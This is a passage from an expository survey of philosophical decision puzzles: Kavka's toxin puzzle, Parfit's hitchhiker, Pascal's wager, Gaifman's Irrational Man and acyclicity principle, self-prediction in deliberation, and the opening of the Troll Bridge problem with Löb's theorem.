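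Ted, a character in Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), is a counterexample to the weaker version. A curse makes him drink every vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he does so intentionally. He keeps each intention until he finds a sufficient reason to drop it. Ted has no good reason to drink, but he can intend to, because he will be drinking anyway and so will have no reason to drop the intention. Mele concludes that ordinary people can't intend to drink because they are convinced they won't even try. Rudy-Hiller thinks they are convinced of this because they foresee no motive that could explain their drinking intentionally. A motive in this sense doesn't have to be a good reason, so the account allows people to intend things they know to be foolish.

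Neither account helps an ordinary solver, who expects neither to try nor to have a motive. To win, the solver needs a way around one of the first two premises. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests a way around the first, taken from the psychologist George Ainslie. In a "private side bet", a person stakes their confidence in their own future resolutions on keeping the present one. Breaking it would then damage that confidence, so they have a reason to drink. This is close to the self-promise that Kavka allows only to unusual people, and it works only if the person would lose confidence after backing out of something so pointless.

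### Plans adopted for their benefits

The philosopher David Gauthier accepts that drinking will bring nothing but illness and still rejects the second premise. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts from a story, adapted from Hume, of two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. The first has crops to harvest next week, and the neighbour's are due a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about the neighbour, so returning the neighbour's help would take work and bring no benefit. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and won't help without a sincere assurance that the help will be returned. A farmer who believes it will be rational to break that assurance can't give it sincerely, so both harvest alone.

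Gauthier blames the farmer's way of deliberating. In his view, we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how well a life goes, including the effect of the acts they make possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. He proposes that people who have made a commitment compare how their life will go if they keep it with how it would have gone if they had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, they should keep it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and they should do whatever is best now.

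By this test, the farmer should return the help. A buyer who offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay $100, provided it is worth that much to the buyer. But someone who forgot about an important interview when promising to attend a trivial meeting may break the promise. Drinking the toxin easily passes the test, because a millionaire who is ill for a day is better off than someone who never formed the intention. Gauthier concludes that the solver should drink, and that a solver who accepts this can form the intention.

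To people who find this mad, he offers another case. Suppose the solver could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that will deliver the toxin in the morning, and the donor would accept this as proof of the intention. Most people would think a million dollars worth the discomfort. Making up one's mind would achieve the same result without the uncomfortable night. But the difficulty lies in the morning's choice, which the straps remove, while a solver who has only made up their mind must still choose whether to drink.

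Gauthier's test applies to threats, the subject that led Kavka to the puzzle. If a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane and the neighbour ignores the threat, carrying it out leaves the farmer worse off than making no threat. A rational farmer therefore won't carry it out, and can't sincerely make it. Gauthier, who had defended nuclear deterrence in earlier work, admits that this result would be embarrassing.

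His opponents give the same kind of answer as defenders of two-boxing. They say that a person can benefit from becoming someone who would drink, but that drinking is still irrational. Gauthier suggests that Derek Parfit may hold this view, and Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) is a second attempt to refute Gauthier. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy also denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, and he rejects both Gauthier's argument and a separate one that relies on a promise to oneself. A solver who accepts the opponents' position will expect not to drink, and so will not get the million.

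### When to reconsider

Michael Bratman also thinks that plans should constrain later choices to some degree, but not enough to justify drinking. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he explains that people make plans because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans would be useless if people kept reconsidering them. Someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in without thinking again, even if thinking again would have led them to choose a concert instead. This is reasonable because the habit of not reconsidering benefits them over time.

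Edward McClennen, who defended "resolute choice", argued that the same reasoning supports drinking. On his view, a habit of sticking to plans would win the million, and tonight's self and tomorrow's self face a coordination problem like any other. Bratman replies that habits should govern only cases in which it isn't obvious that reconsidering would be better, and that it is obvious once the solver is in front of the glass. He compares McClennen's solver to a utilitarian who adopts a rule for its good consequences and then follows it when breaking it would plainly do more good, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". Bratman allows that a designer of an artificial planner might reasonably build in resolute choice, because the designer only has to ask which policy works best overall, while the solver also has to justify the act of drinking.

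If every plan gave way whenever the solver's preferences changed, though, nobody could resist temptation. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, deals with this by appealing to later regret. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, recounts his example of Ann, who wants to have one beer at dinner and then read, but always prefers a second beer after the first. If she has it, she will later wish she had kept to her plan, so she should keep to it. A solver who doesn't drink the toxin will have no such regret. Rudy-Hiller explains that Bratman combines this condition with a principle that people should form an intention only if they expect it will be rational to carry it out. The intention to drink the toxin fails that requirement, so Bratman's solver doesn't get paid. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds the appeal to regret a particularly compelling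 way to resolve the puzzle.

The appeal to regret explains the difference between the beer and the toxin, but Gauthier could object that Bratman's solver will have a bigger regret, that of not having a million dollars. Bratman's condition excludes this regret because it covers only regret about the afternoon's choice, when the solver can no longer get the money. The two philosophers disagree about whether to judge a choice by the whole course of action it belongs to or only by what it can still change.

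### Deciding before midnight

Wolfgang Spohn thinks that even a CDT solver can win the money. His *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) uses a milder version of the puzzle, with $10,000 at stake and three hours of sickness. The usual causal model includes the drinking, the sickness it causes, the scanner's reading and the payment. It has no causal path from the drinking to the payment, so not drinking is the dominant act.

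Spohn says that this model omits the decision. He adds it as a separate event before midnight that causes the scanner to register an intention and the solver to drink the next day. The solver should therefore compare the effects of each decision. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and three hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings neither, so the solver should decide to drink. In a model without the decision, drinking seems to affect the earlier scan, but only because the decision causes both.

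In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn illustrates this with a variation on the smoking lesion. Suppose the desire to smoke, rather than a lesion, causes the cancer, and does so independently of any smoke. Spohn thinks a rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. He likewise treats the decision to drink as a state of mind with effects of its own.

Spohn grants that the solver can decide again the next day, and that doing so may even be reasonable if something unexpected happens. But a solver who plans to decide again has not yet decided. Deciding early includes intending not to reopen the question, and people differ in how well they can do that. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem requires very little of this "commitment power", the toxin puzzle a fair amount, and resisting the Sirens more than any human has, which is why Ulysses needed ropes.

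His account explains how winning could be compatible with CDT, provided the solver can settle whether to drink before midnight. Under Kavka's fourth premise, an ordinary solver cannot do this, because the benefits of having decided are not reasons to drink. Spohn counts those benefits when he works out which decision is best, and he sees nothing miraculous in sticking to a decision made on that basis. Whether people can do so is partly a psychological question, and the puzzle gives no evidence either way.

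Spohn had defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before he extended this account to Newcomb's problem. If an early decision causes both the prediction and the choice, a CDT solver should decide to take one box. The account fits Newcomb's problem less well than the toxin puzzle, because a solver may first hear of the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that such a person may discover they were committed to one-boxing all along, but concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

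The same idea lies behind dependency equilibria, the subject of Spohn's 2003 paper. In a dependency equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given what their own act indicates about the other's. One-boxers compare their options in this way, but the definition of psychological Nash equilibrium leaves this comparison out. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, and Spohn argues that it makes causal sense if the players' decisions have become causally entangled before they act.

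### The driver and the billionaire

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the solver also gets the benefit first, from a driver who reads intentions. Gauthier's test gives the same answer as for the toxin. The solver should follow through and pay, because paying $1,000 leaves them far better off than if they had made no promise and stayed in the desert.

The two problems differ in whether the later act matters to the person giving the reward. The billionaire pays for an intention and doesn't care whether the solver drinks the toxin. A solver who sincerely intended to drink it and then changed their mind would still have met every term of the contract. The driver wants the $1,000 and uses the promise only to predict whether the solver will pay. If the driver rescues only people who will really pay, no one can be rescued and then refuse, so the solver has to pay after being rescued. A driver who could foresee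 the payment directly would not need to know what the solver intends.

This makes the hitchhiker problem more like Newcomb's problem than the toxin puzzle is. FDT's argument for paying the driver also supports drinking the toxin only if the scanner's reading depends on what the solver's decision procedure will do in the afternoon. That dependence is doubtful if past winners drank less often than past losers, as in one of Kavka's variants. An FDT solver would then have to work out whether the scanner detects a disposition that lasts until the afternoon or a state that can vanish by morning.

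The hitchhiker also has ordinary reasons to pay, such as gratitude and the driver's lost time. Decision theorists set these aside to isolate the problem, but such reasons may explain why paying seems more natural than drinking the toxin, which benefits nobody.

### Believing for gain

The billionaire doesn't mind that the solver wants the intention only for the money, but other observers might. The classic case is Blaise Pascal's wager, in the *Pensées* (1670). Pascal argued that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that a believer stands to gain infinite happiness if God exists and to lose only something finite if not. If the probability p that God exists is above zero, p times an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. On these terms, and leaving aside gods with opposed demands, everyone should believe.

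Pascal's wager gives a reason for wanting to believe in God, but it isn't evidence that God exists. A person persuaded by it has the same trouble as the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle, because both have a strong reason to be in a certain state of mind but lack the kind of reason that normally produces it. A god who values sincerity may also turn away someone who believes for gain. William James wrote in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that if he and his readers were in God's place, they would probably enjoy denying such calculating believers their reward.

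Pascal anticipated the first difficulty. His imagined unbeliever protests that his nature makes him unable to believe. Pascal tells him to do what others in his position did: take holy water, have masses said, and behave in every way as if he believed. In time, Pascal says, this will make him believe quite naturally. Kavka's solver can't use this gradual method, because midnight is only hours away and the contract forbids tampering with one's own mind.

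Habit also resolves part of the sincerity objection. If the practice works, the convert no longer pretends, and a god who looks only for real belief will find it. But a god who also cares why the convert took up the practice won't be satisfied, because the convert still did it for the reward.

### States that can't be reached by aiming at them

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster studied such cases more generally. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he described states that are "essentially by-products", meaning that they come about only through actions done for some other purpose. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake because of the effort. People who try to be spontaneous monitor themselves, which prevents spontaneity. Someone who acts modestly to impress others is not being modest.

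Indirect methods sometimes get round this, as a sleeping pill does for the insomniac. Gauthier allows the same for belief, and credits Elster, following Pascal, with discussing how people can reach a belief indirectly. Elster argued that Pascal's convert must also forget having chosen the belief for its benefits, because it is hard to go on believing something while thinking that one believes it only for the reward.

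Some states that people want for their self-image do not raise this difficulty. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe a person who behaves altruistically in order to think of themselves as an altruist, and so may not truly be one. By contrast, a person who gives up cigarettes in order to think of themselves as someone who can has really given them up. The motive matters in the first case because altruism partly consists in having a certain motive. An observer can therefore tell people about a reward for abstinence without making their abstinence any less real, but an observer who rewards altruism risks giving everyone a second motive and can no longer be sure which one they are acting on.

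Much then depends on whether the observer judges a motive by what it is now or by how it arose. Suppose someone starts visiting a sick neighbour in the hope of an inheritance and after some years comes to visit out of affection. An observer who considers only the visitor's current motive should reward them, but one who requires that hope of reward never played a part should not. Under the second standard, wanting the reward disqualifies every deliberate attempt to earn it, much as Gaifman's acyclicity principle bans choosing an option for the sake of having chosen it.

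### What a perfect mind reader leaves open

A solver who wants a reward of this kind can try to deceive the observer, change only the act, or change the disposition behind it. Whether deception works depends on the observer's accuracy. Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's scanner with a fallible lie detector that accepts a true statement of intention with probability s and catches a false one with probability r. A solver who sincerely intends to drink, and does so, can expect s × $1,000,000 less the cost of the illness. A liar can expect (1 − r) × $1,000,000 and stays well. Sincerity pays better if (s + r − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than the illness costs.

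Wapner estimates that both probabilities are between 0.7 and 0.8 for current methods. At 0.75, a sincere solver expects $750,000 before counting the illness and a liar expects $250,000, so even someone who can't form the intention should take the test. If the detector is perfect, lying earns nothing. If it does no better than chance, both expect $500,000, and the sincere solver gains nothing by accepting the illness.

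If a perfect mind reader rewards a state of mind, changing only the act doesn't earn the reward. A person who drinks the toxin without having intended to at midnight gets ill without earning the reward, and one who prays without believing has not met Pascal's condition. The act still matters to the driver, but the hitchhiker can't plan to look honest in the desert and then refuse to pay in the city, because the driver would see the plan. Acts can also matter indirectly by changing the person who performs them, as Pascal hoped prayer would.

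That leaves changing the disposition. Perfect mind reading doesn't rule this out, and in one way makes it safer, since an honest solver no longer risks being mistaken for a liar. If people persuade themselves of something, the observer correctly sees what they now believe, so the observer isn't deceived. But the change has to be real, including any drawbacks it brings. Gauthier makes this point about a farmer who tries to adopt a new view of rationality just long enough to give the assurance. The farmer can't arrange to drop the view afterwards, and if the farmer could, the neighbour would presumably realise it and stay at home.

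If the mind reader also examines how a disposition arose, a solver who acquires it to earn the reward will not receive it, even if the change is complete. The mind reader can still reward people who changed for another reason, such as the visitor who grew fond of the neighbour without ever having heard of the inheritance.

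## Rewards for acting irrationally

Kavka's billionaire and Pascal's God want the solver to be in a particular state of mind, but an observer could instead want the solver to reason badly. Gaifman (1999) explores this in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* with a puzzle he calls the Irrational Man. Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each and lets him take either the left-hand box or both. Before Adam chooses, Z promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Z is trustworthy, knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly, so he has no hope of fooling Z.

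Adam's reasoning goes round in a circle:

1. Without the bonus, taking both boxes is rational, because $20 is more than $10.
2. Taking one box therefore looks irrational, and should bring $10 plus the bonus, or $110.
3. But a person who takes one box because he expects $110 is acting rationally, so Z will not pay the bonus.
4. Taking both boxes now looks like the irrational choice, and should bring $120.
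5. But a person who takes both boxes because he expects $120 is also acting rationally, so Z will not pay then either.

Whichever option Adam takes, he will regret it at once, because the other will look better.

Z's bonus depends on what Adam believes when he chooses, so the same box can bring him $10 or $110. Gaifman counts a choice as irrational if the solver believes that another option would be better, and as rational if the solver believes that no other option would be. If the solver has neither belief, the choice is neither rational nor irrational, and the circle arises whether or not Z also pays the bonus for such choices.

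### A promise that works like the Liar

The Liar is the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. One way to resolve the paradox is to classify the sentence as neither true nor false. Similarly, Adam can conclude that no rational choice will meet Z's condition, ignore the promise and take both boxes for $20.

Both escapes lead to a further problem. One form of the Strengthened Liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is neither true nor false, then it isn't true. But then things are as the sentence describes, so it is true. Adam has the same difficulty. If taking both boxes is the only rational choice, then taking one would be irrational and so would earn the bonus. He therefore ought to take one.

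Gaifman blocks both arguments in the same way. To find out whether the Liar is true, one has to know whether it is true, so the search never ends. He concludes that the sentence has no truth conditions and describes nothing, so nobody can argue from what it describes. Z's promise likewise gives Adam no condition he can use while choosing. Adam knows that one box is worse than two, but he can't infer that taking one would satisfy Z. He should take both boxes and expect $20.

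Adam's case differs from the Liar, which has no truth value for anyone, because Z can check afterwards whether Adam met the condition. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing it was the worse option, Z would give him $100. Gaifman compares the case to "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone except Moore can assert coherently.

Irrational people can therefore leave with $110 while rational people leave with $20. One-boxers make a similar complaint about two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but they can tell two-boxers what to do instead. Nobody can give Adam useful advice, because if he follows it for the money, he acts rationally and Z doesn't pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the problem is unfair because the outcome depends on why Adam acts as well as what he does.

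### Is the game consistent?

Some people told Gaifman that the game was inconsistent. The bonus would give Adam the most money, so Z seems to be telling him that he will do best if and only if he acts so as not to do best. Gaifman replies that the contradiction arises only if a rational choice can bring Adam the bonus, and none can. Adam is left with an ordinary choice between $10 and $20, and the promised bonus is no use to him.

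Another suggestion was that Adam should toss a coin, since he can't tell which option is better. Tossing it would be rational, so he would lose the bonus and the puzzle would be resolved. Gaifman treats the toss as a third option. Adam can work out that choosing it rationally won't bring the bonus, so it is worth $15 on average, less than the $20 from taking both boxes. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, the circular reasoning starts again unless Adam leaves the promise out of his reasoning.

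Deciding to act on impulse doesn't help either. According to Gaifman, a person who decides to follow an impulse has already made a choice, and the impulse only carries it out. If Adam made that choice to get the bonus, the choice was rational.

In a companion puzzle, the Rational Man, Z pays the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and gets the $120 he expects. But the bonus still gives him no extra reason to take both, because Z pays it only for the choice that was already best without it. Suppose the second box is locked and opening it costs $11. It contains only $10, so the rational choice is to leave it shut. If Adam pays to open it for the sake of the bonus, he acts irrationally and loses the bonus.

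Gaifman matches this puzzle with the Truth Teller, the sentence "This sentence is true". We can call that sentence either true or false without contradiction, but nothing could settle which it is.

### Cassandra and the loan

Gaifman's next example relies on an adviser with a good record rather than a strange offer. Clive asks his friend Eve to lend him $1,000 without security, and promises to repay it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then Cassandra, who has often predicted people's behaviour correctly, warns her that Clive will probably break his promise. Cassandra also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears of this prediction.

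Eve assigns a utility of 13 to a loan that Clive repays with interest, 7 to one that he repays without interest, and −16 to one that he never repays. Not lending has a utility of 0. She averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's, giving more weight to whoever has the better record.

| | Repaid with interest (13) | Repaid without interest (7) | Never repaid (−16) | Expected utility of lending |
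|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's own view | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.90 |
| Cassandra's view | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −3.30 |
| Weights of 0.2 on Eve, 0.8 on Cassandra | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Weights of 0.3 on Eve, 0.7 on Cassandra | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | +0.36 |

Eve starts with a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra, so lending is worth −0.86 and Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about Eve false and damage Cassandra's record. If Eve's weight on Cassandra then falls to 0.7, lending is worth +0.36 and Eve should lend. But lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

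Lending and refusing are equally good when Cassandra's weight is about 0.73, so the circle arises only if one more success or failure can move her weight past that value. One more result would hardly matter if her record were long, but a short record and a simple rule are enough to produce the circle. In another version, Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, so Cassandra no longer counts as an expert and Eve should have lent. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, so she should have taken Cassandra's advice and refused.

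Gaifman answers that Eve can let an expert's advice guide her choice, or use the choice to judge the expert, but can't do both at once. He thinks she should leave the prediction about herself out of her deliberation and refuse the loan. The prediction's failure will then count against Cassandra the next time Eve needs advice. Gaifman denies that Eve has any rational ground for regret after refusing. This is the hardest part of his answer to accept, because Eve will trust Cassandra less once she has refused, and by her own figures lending will then look better.

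The case of the prophet Jonah is similar but involves no conflict. If Jonah gives someone advice and adds that he knows they will take it, taking it improves his record, which seems to give them another reason to take it. Gaifman excludes this reason too.

### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman draws a general rule from these cases, the acyclicity principle. A solver can describe any choice as "I make A true, for reasons R", and R may refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. The principle allows Adam's reason for taking both boxes, that $20 is more than $10, because it doesn't mention his choosing. It excludes his reason for switching to one box, which is that choosing both would be rational and would therefore lose him the bonus.

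Gaifman would accept the principle even if there were no paradoxes. He argues that people can bring about an act but not their reasons for it. For example, it makes no sense to distinguish trying not to hurt a friend from trying not to hurt the friend *intentionally*.

Gaifman makes an exception for solvers who refer to their own choosing in order to affect what someone else believes about it. For example, someone might drive to the airport for a friend who needs no help, so that the friend will know they chose to come. Gaifman calls this signalling, and thinks it underlies tokens of friendship, hostile gestures and communication in general. He sees no point in signalling to oneself, unless the person is in effect two people. His example is the woman in Godard's film *Breathless* who turns her lover in to the police to convince herself that she doesn't love him.

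To show the limits of signalling, Gaifman imagines that Z offers $100 for *choosing* to make A true. The solver can convince Z that the act was intentional by doing A with visible effort. But suppose Z attaches a device to the solver's head that detects whether the act was truly chosen. Gaifman thinks it is incoherent to ask the solver to manipulate the device by putting themselves in the state of choosing A, because nobody can try to have an intention just for the sake of having it. The device resembles the scanner in the toxin puzzle.

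This seems too strict for an ordinary act. Someone who does A on purpose to earn $100 has chosen to do A, and the device should register that. The difficulty arises when the device tests for a particular reason, such as kindness, or for a choice made against the solver's own judgement. Z wants the latter from Adam.

### Observers who can be impressed

Adam's position changes if Z isn't omniscient. Suppose Z has decided to reward irrationality but hasn't told Adam, who hears about it from someone else. Adam believes Z doesn't know he has heard. He can then take one box so that Z will think him irrational, and collect $110. He reasons about his choice only as something Z will have a belief about, so the exception for signalling allows this.

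The exception does not let Adam aim at an omniscient Z's beliefs about his choice, because an omniscient observer will believe that Adam is irrational only if he is. Taking one box so that Z will believe him irrational therefore amounts to taking one box so as to be irrational, and the reasoning is circular again. With an observer who can be impressed, the belief can differ from the fact, so Adam can aim at the belief alone.

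Gaifman argues that *deceptive* signalling is useless against an omniscient observer. The airport trip can still express affection to a perfect judge of character if the affection is real. Such an observer only prevents people from seeming kinder than they are or, in Adam's case, more foolish.

### Newcomb's problem as a loop

The acyclicity principle seems to favour two-boxing, because one-boxers infer the contents of the opaque box from their own choice. Gaifman calls an event a "given-world event" if the solver judges that the choice has no bearing on it. The solver's probabilities must make such events independent of the choice, so that P(event | act) = P(event). If the contents of the box are a given-world event, the case for one-boxing is cyclic, and the solver should take both boxes.

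Gaifman nevertheless recommends taking one box. He thinks the perfect predictor only confuses matters, and instead imagines a solver who has played and watched many rounds. In those rounds, the opaque box has nearly always held the money for one-boxers and nearly always been empty for two-boxers. In his view, this solver can't keep saying that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. He compares people who refuse to learn from such evidence to someone who sees a coin land tails 90 times out of 100 and still bets on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical. Two-boxers may complain that nature discriminates against them, but they can escape this by taking one box, unlike victims of most discrimination.

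This verdict doesn't come from the acyclicity principle. Solvers must first decide which events their choice bears on, and two-boxers will say it never bears on the past. Gaifman grants that causation usually settles this question, but makes an exception for Newcomb's problem because the evidence is so strong. He makes no exception for the usual argument for cooperating with a twin, which he rejects as cyclic.

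Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, claims that Newcomb's problem is itself a disguised version of the Liar. He starts from two premises:

1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. On this view the predictor acts as a mirror, so the solver is playing a prisoner's dilemma against himself, and neither choice is right. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) lists several other philosophers who hold this "no-box" view, including Maitzen and Wilson, who argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that an infinite regress prevents anyone from setting up the problem. Slezak disagrees about the cause. He thinks the problem is as intelligible as the Liar, and that both are paradoxical because people can understand them.

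Slezak's derivation has a false premise. A solver who thought the demon had predicted two-boxing would have no reason to do the opposite, since the opaque box would then be empty. A CDT solver takes both boxes, and a demon who predicts this is right. A demon can also correctly predict one-boxing. The premise does fit the traveller in Death in Damascus, who always wants to be in the city Death did not predict.

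Slezak also describes how a laboratory could run the game. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person becomes aware of deciding, and a computer could fill the opaque box or leave it empty accordingly. If this worked, people could play the game and leave with money, so the game would not be contradictory, though it might still have no right answer.

### May solvers predict their own choices?

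Gaifman's principle implies that, while deliberating, solvers should not estimate how likely they are to choose each option. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak version, in which deliberating solvers can't be certain that they will or won't choose an option, from a strong version, in which they can't assign any probabilities to their options. Levi and Spohn defend the strong version.

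The strong version also restricts what solvers can believe about other things. Let A be the act of taking one box and E the event that the opaque box is full. If the solver has a probability for E and knows how strongly E depends on A, a probability for A follows:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a solver who thinks the box is 70% likely to be full must also think they are 75% likely to take one box, because (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Under the strong version, the solver can't assign any probability to the box being full.

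Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of a choice given a prediction. To work out the probability of a prediction given a choice, solvers need prior probabilities for the predictions, and these fix probabilities for their own choices. But the usual argument for one-boxing avoids this objection because it starts from the probability that the predictor is right given each choice. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, denies both that CDT requires solvers to predict their own acts and that deliberation prevents them from doing so.

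Spohn has two arguments for the strong version. The first is that probabilities for one's own acts have no use, because solvers choose the act they like best, however likely they were to choose it. The second is that bets can't measure these probabilities. Someone who gives an event a probability of 2/3 should think it fair to pay $10 for a bet that returns $15, or $4 for one that returns $6. When the event is their own act, however, they care only about the profit. Suppose the act would be their best option only if it brought a profit of more than $4. They will buy the $10 bet and perform the act for a $5 profit, but they will refuse the $4 bet because it offers a profit of only $2, even though the price is two-thirds of the return in both bets.

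Levi also argues from bets. Suppose a solver prefers option a to option b, and someone offers her a bet that pays a prize if she chooses a. She could pay any price up to the full prize, choose a and lose nothing. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability that she will choose a, then she is certain that she will. But Levi holds that people don't have an option if they are certain they won't take it. Only the best options would then remain, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this result by denying that solvers have probabilities for their own choices, although he grants that having them would be useless rather than incoherent.

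Rabinowicz and Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), both think the problem is with the bets. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake in a panic. A bet that changes a probability is a bad way to measure it, but that doesn't mean there was no probability to measure.

Rabinowicz adds that a solver may be willing to choose a and bet on it without being willing to accept the bet on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate unless she is sure she will change lanes. Levi replies that a deliberating solver controls both the act and the bet, and so has no such doubts. That is true when she decides on both together, but then the price she would pay for the bet reflects her plan rather than how likely she previously thought the act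 was.

Hájek also denies that rational solvers must be certain that they will choose rationally. They may have evidence that they sometimes don't, and they may need time to find out which option is best. He points out that someone who is certain to order red wine is still able to order white.

Rabinowicz also answers Spohn's claim that the probabilities solvers assign to their own options have no use. Solvers can save effort by thinking less about options that seem both unattractive and unlikely. Revisions to these probabilities also explain why the traveller in Death in Damascus keeps wavering. In accounts of deliberation by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, solvers keep revising the probabilities until they settle. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory is not a theory of how deliberation proceeds.

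Banning self-prediction also has odd effects. If diners think this morning that they will probably order red wine tonight, they must drop that opinion when they start to deliberate, even though they have learned nothing against it. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, then while he is choosing where to go, he can have no view on whether she will worry. The ban also conflicts with trusting experts. If Eve regards Cassandra as an expert on people's behaviour, she should adopt Cassandra's probability that Eve will lend the money, but the ban prevents Eve from assigning any probability to that.

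*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) accepts some of Hájek's criticisms but argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the ban. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a limited version. They aren't troubled by temporary gaps in a person's opinions, because anyone still working through new evidence has them. They also think that solvers stand in a special relation to their own choices, since onlookers look for evidence of what a solver will do, while solvers normally settle the question by deciding. If a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether they will have toast today, and then whether they expect to order it, the guest has in effect heard the same question twice. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Both predictions and decisions give people a view of their future, but people base a decision on reasons for acting rather than on evidence of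 what is likely.

Liu and Price allow that solvers may remember an earlier forecast of their choice, or carry a phone that makes one for them. They attribute much of the dispute to different uses of words such as "credence" and "agent". *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) similarly finds that Joyce agrees with the ban's defenders on more points than he seems to. For instance, Joyce thinks solvers can predict their own acts, but also that it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should."

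That narrower rule handles Jonah but not Cassandra. Eve treats the likelihood that she will lend as evidence about Cassandra's reliability, and so about Clive, rather than as a reason to lend. If she may do this, she is in the same position as the traveller in Death in Damascus, and can look for a probability of lending at which both options seem equally good. If she were sure she would refuse, Cassandra's weight would be 0.7 and lending would look better. Refusing would look better if she were sure she would lend, so the balancing probability lies between 0 and 1.

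Adam can't escape this way, however likely he thinks he is to take one box. If he believes that taking two boxes is better, taking one would be irrational and bring him $110. If he believes that taking one is better, taking both would be irrational and bring him $120. If he believes that they are equally good, Z will pay no bonus for either, and taking both will bring him $10 more. Even if he is allowed to predict his own choice, Adam has to leave Z's promise out of his reasoning.

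## Observers who judge how the agent reasons

Unlike the observer in the Irrational Man, who pays for a bad reason, the observer in Troll Bridge punishes one. A solver wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying is worth 0. If the solver crosses for a bad reason, such as inconsistent logic, the troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth −10. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The solver is a computer program that acts on what it can prove. It proves that the troll would blow up the bridge if it crossed, so it stays, even though hardly anyone doubts that its logic is consistent and crossing therefore seems safe.

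### Löb's theorem

The solver does its proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove. PA is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains this theorem.

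Löb's theorem, proved by the logician Martin Löb, states that PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true" only when PA also proves S. This is surprising because the quoted statement means only that a proof of S would be reliable. To show that PA proves S, it is therefore enough to show, within PA, that S is true if PA proves it.

Gödel's result is the special case where S is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1.

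Löb's theorem also applies to "PA proves this sentence", which is related to the Truth Teller but, unlike it, can be settled. A proof of the sentence would make it true, so by the theorem, PA proves it.

### Why the solver stays

In a simple version of the program, the solver crosses if it finds a proof in PA that crossing brings +10, and otherwise stays. The troll blows up the bridge if the solver crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let S be the statement "if the solver crosses, the payoff is −10".

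1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the solver crosses.
3. The solver crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing brings +10. PA therefore proves both that crossing brings +10 and that it brings −10.
4. Crossing can't bring both, so PA proves that the solver doesn't cross.
5. PA also proves that the solver does cross, because a proof can retrace the solver's successful search step by step.
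6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
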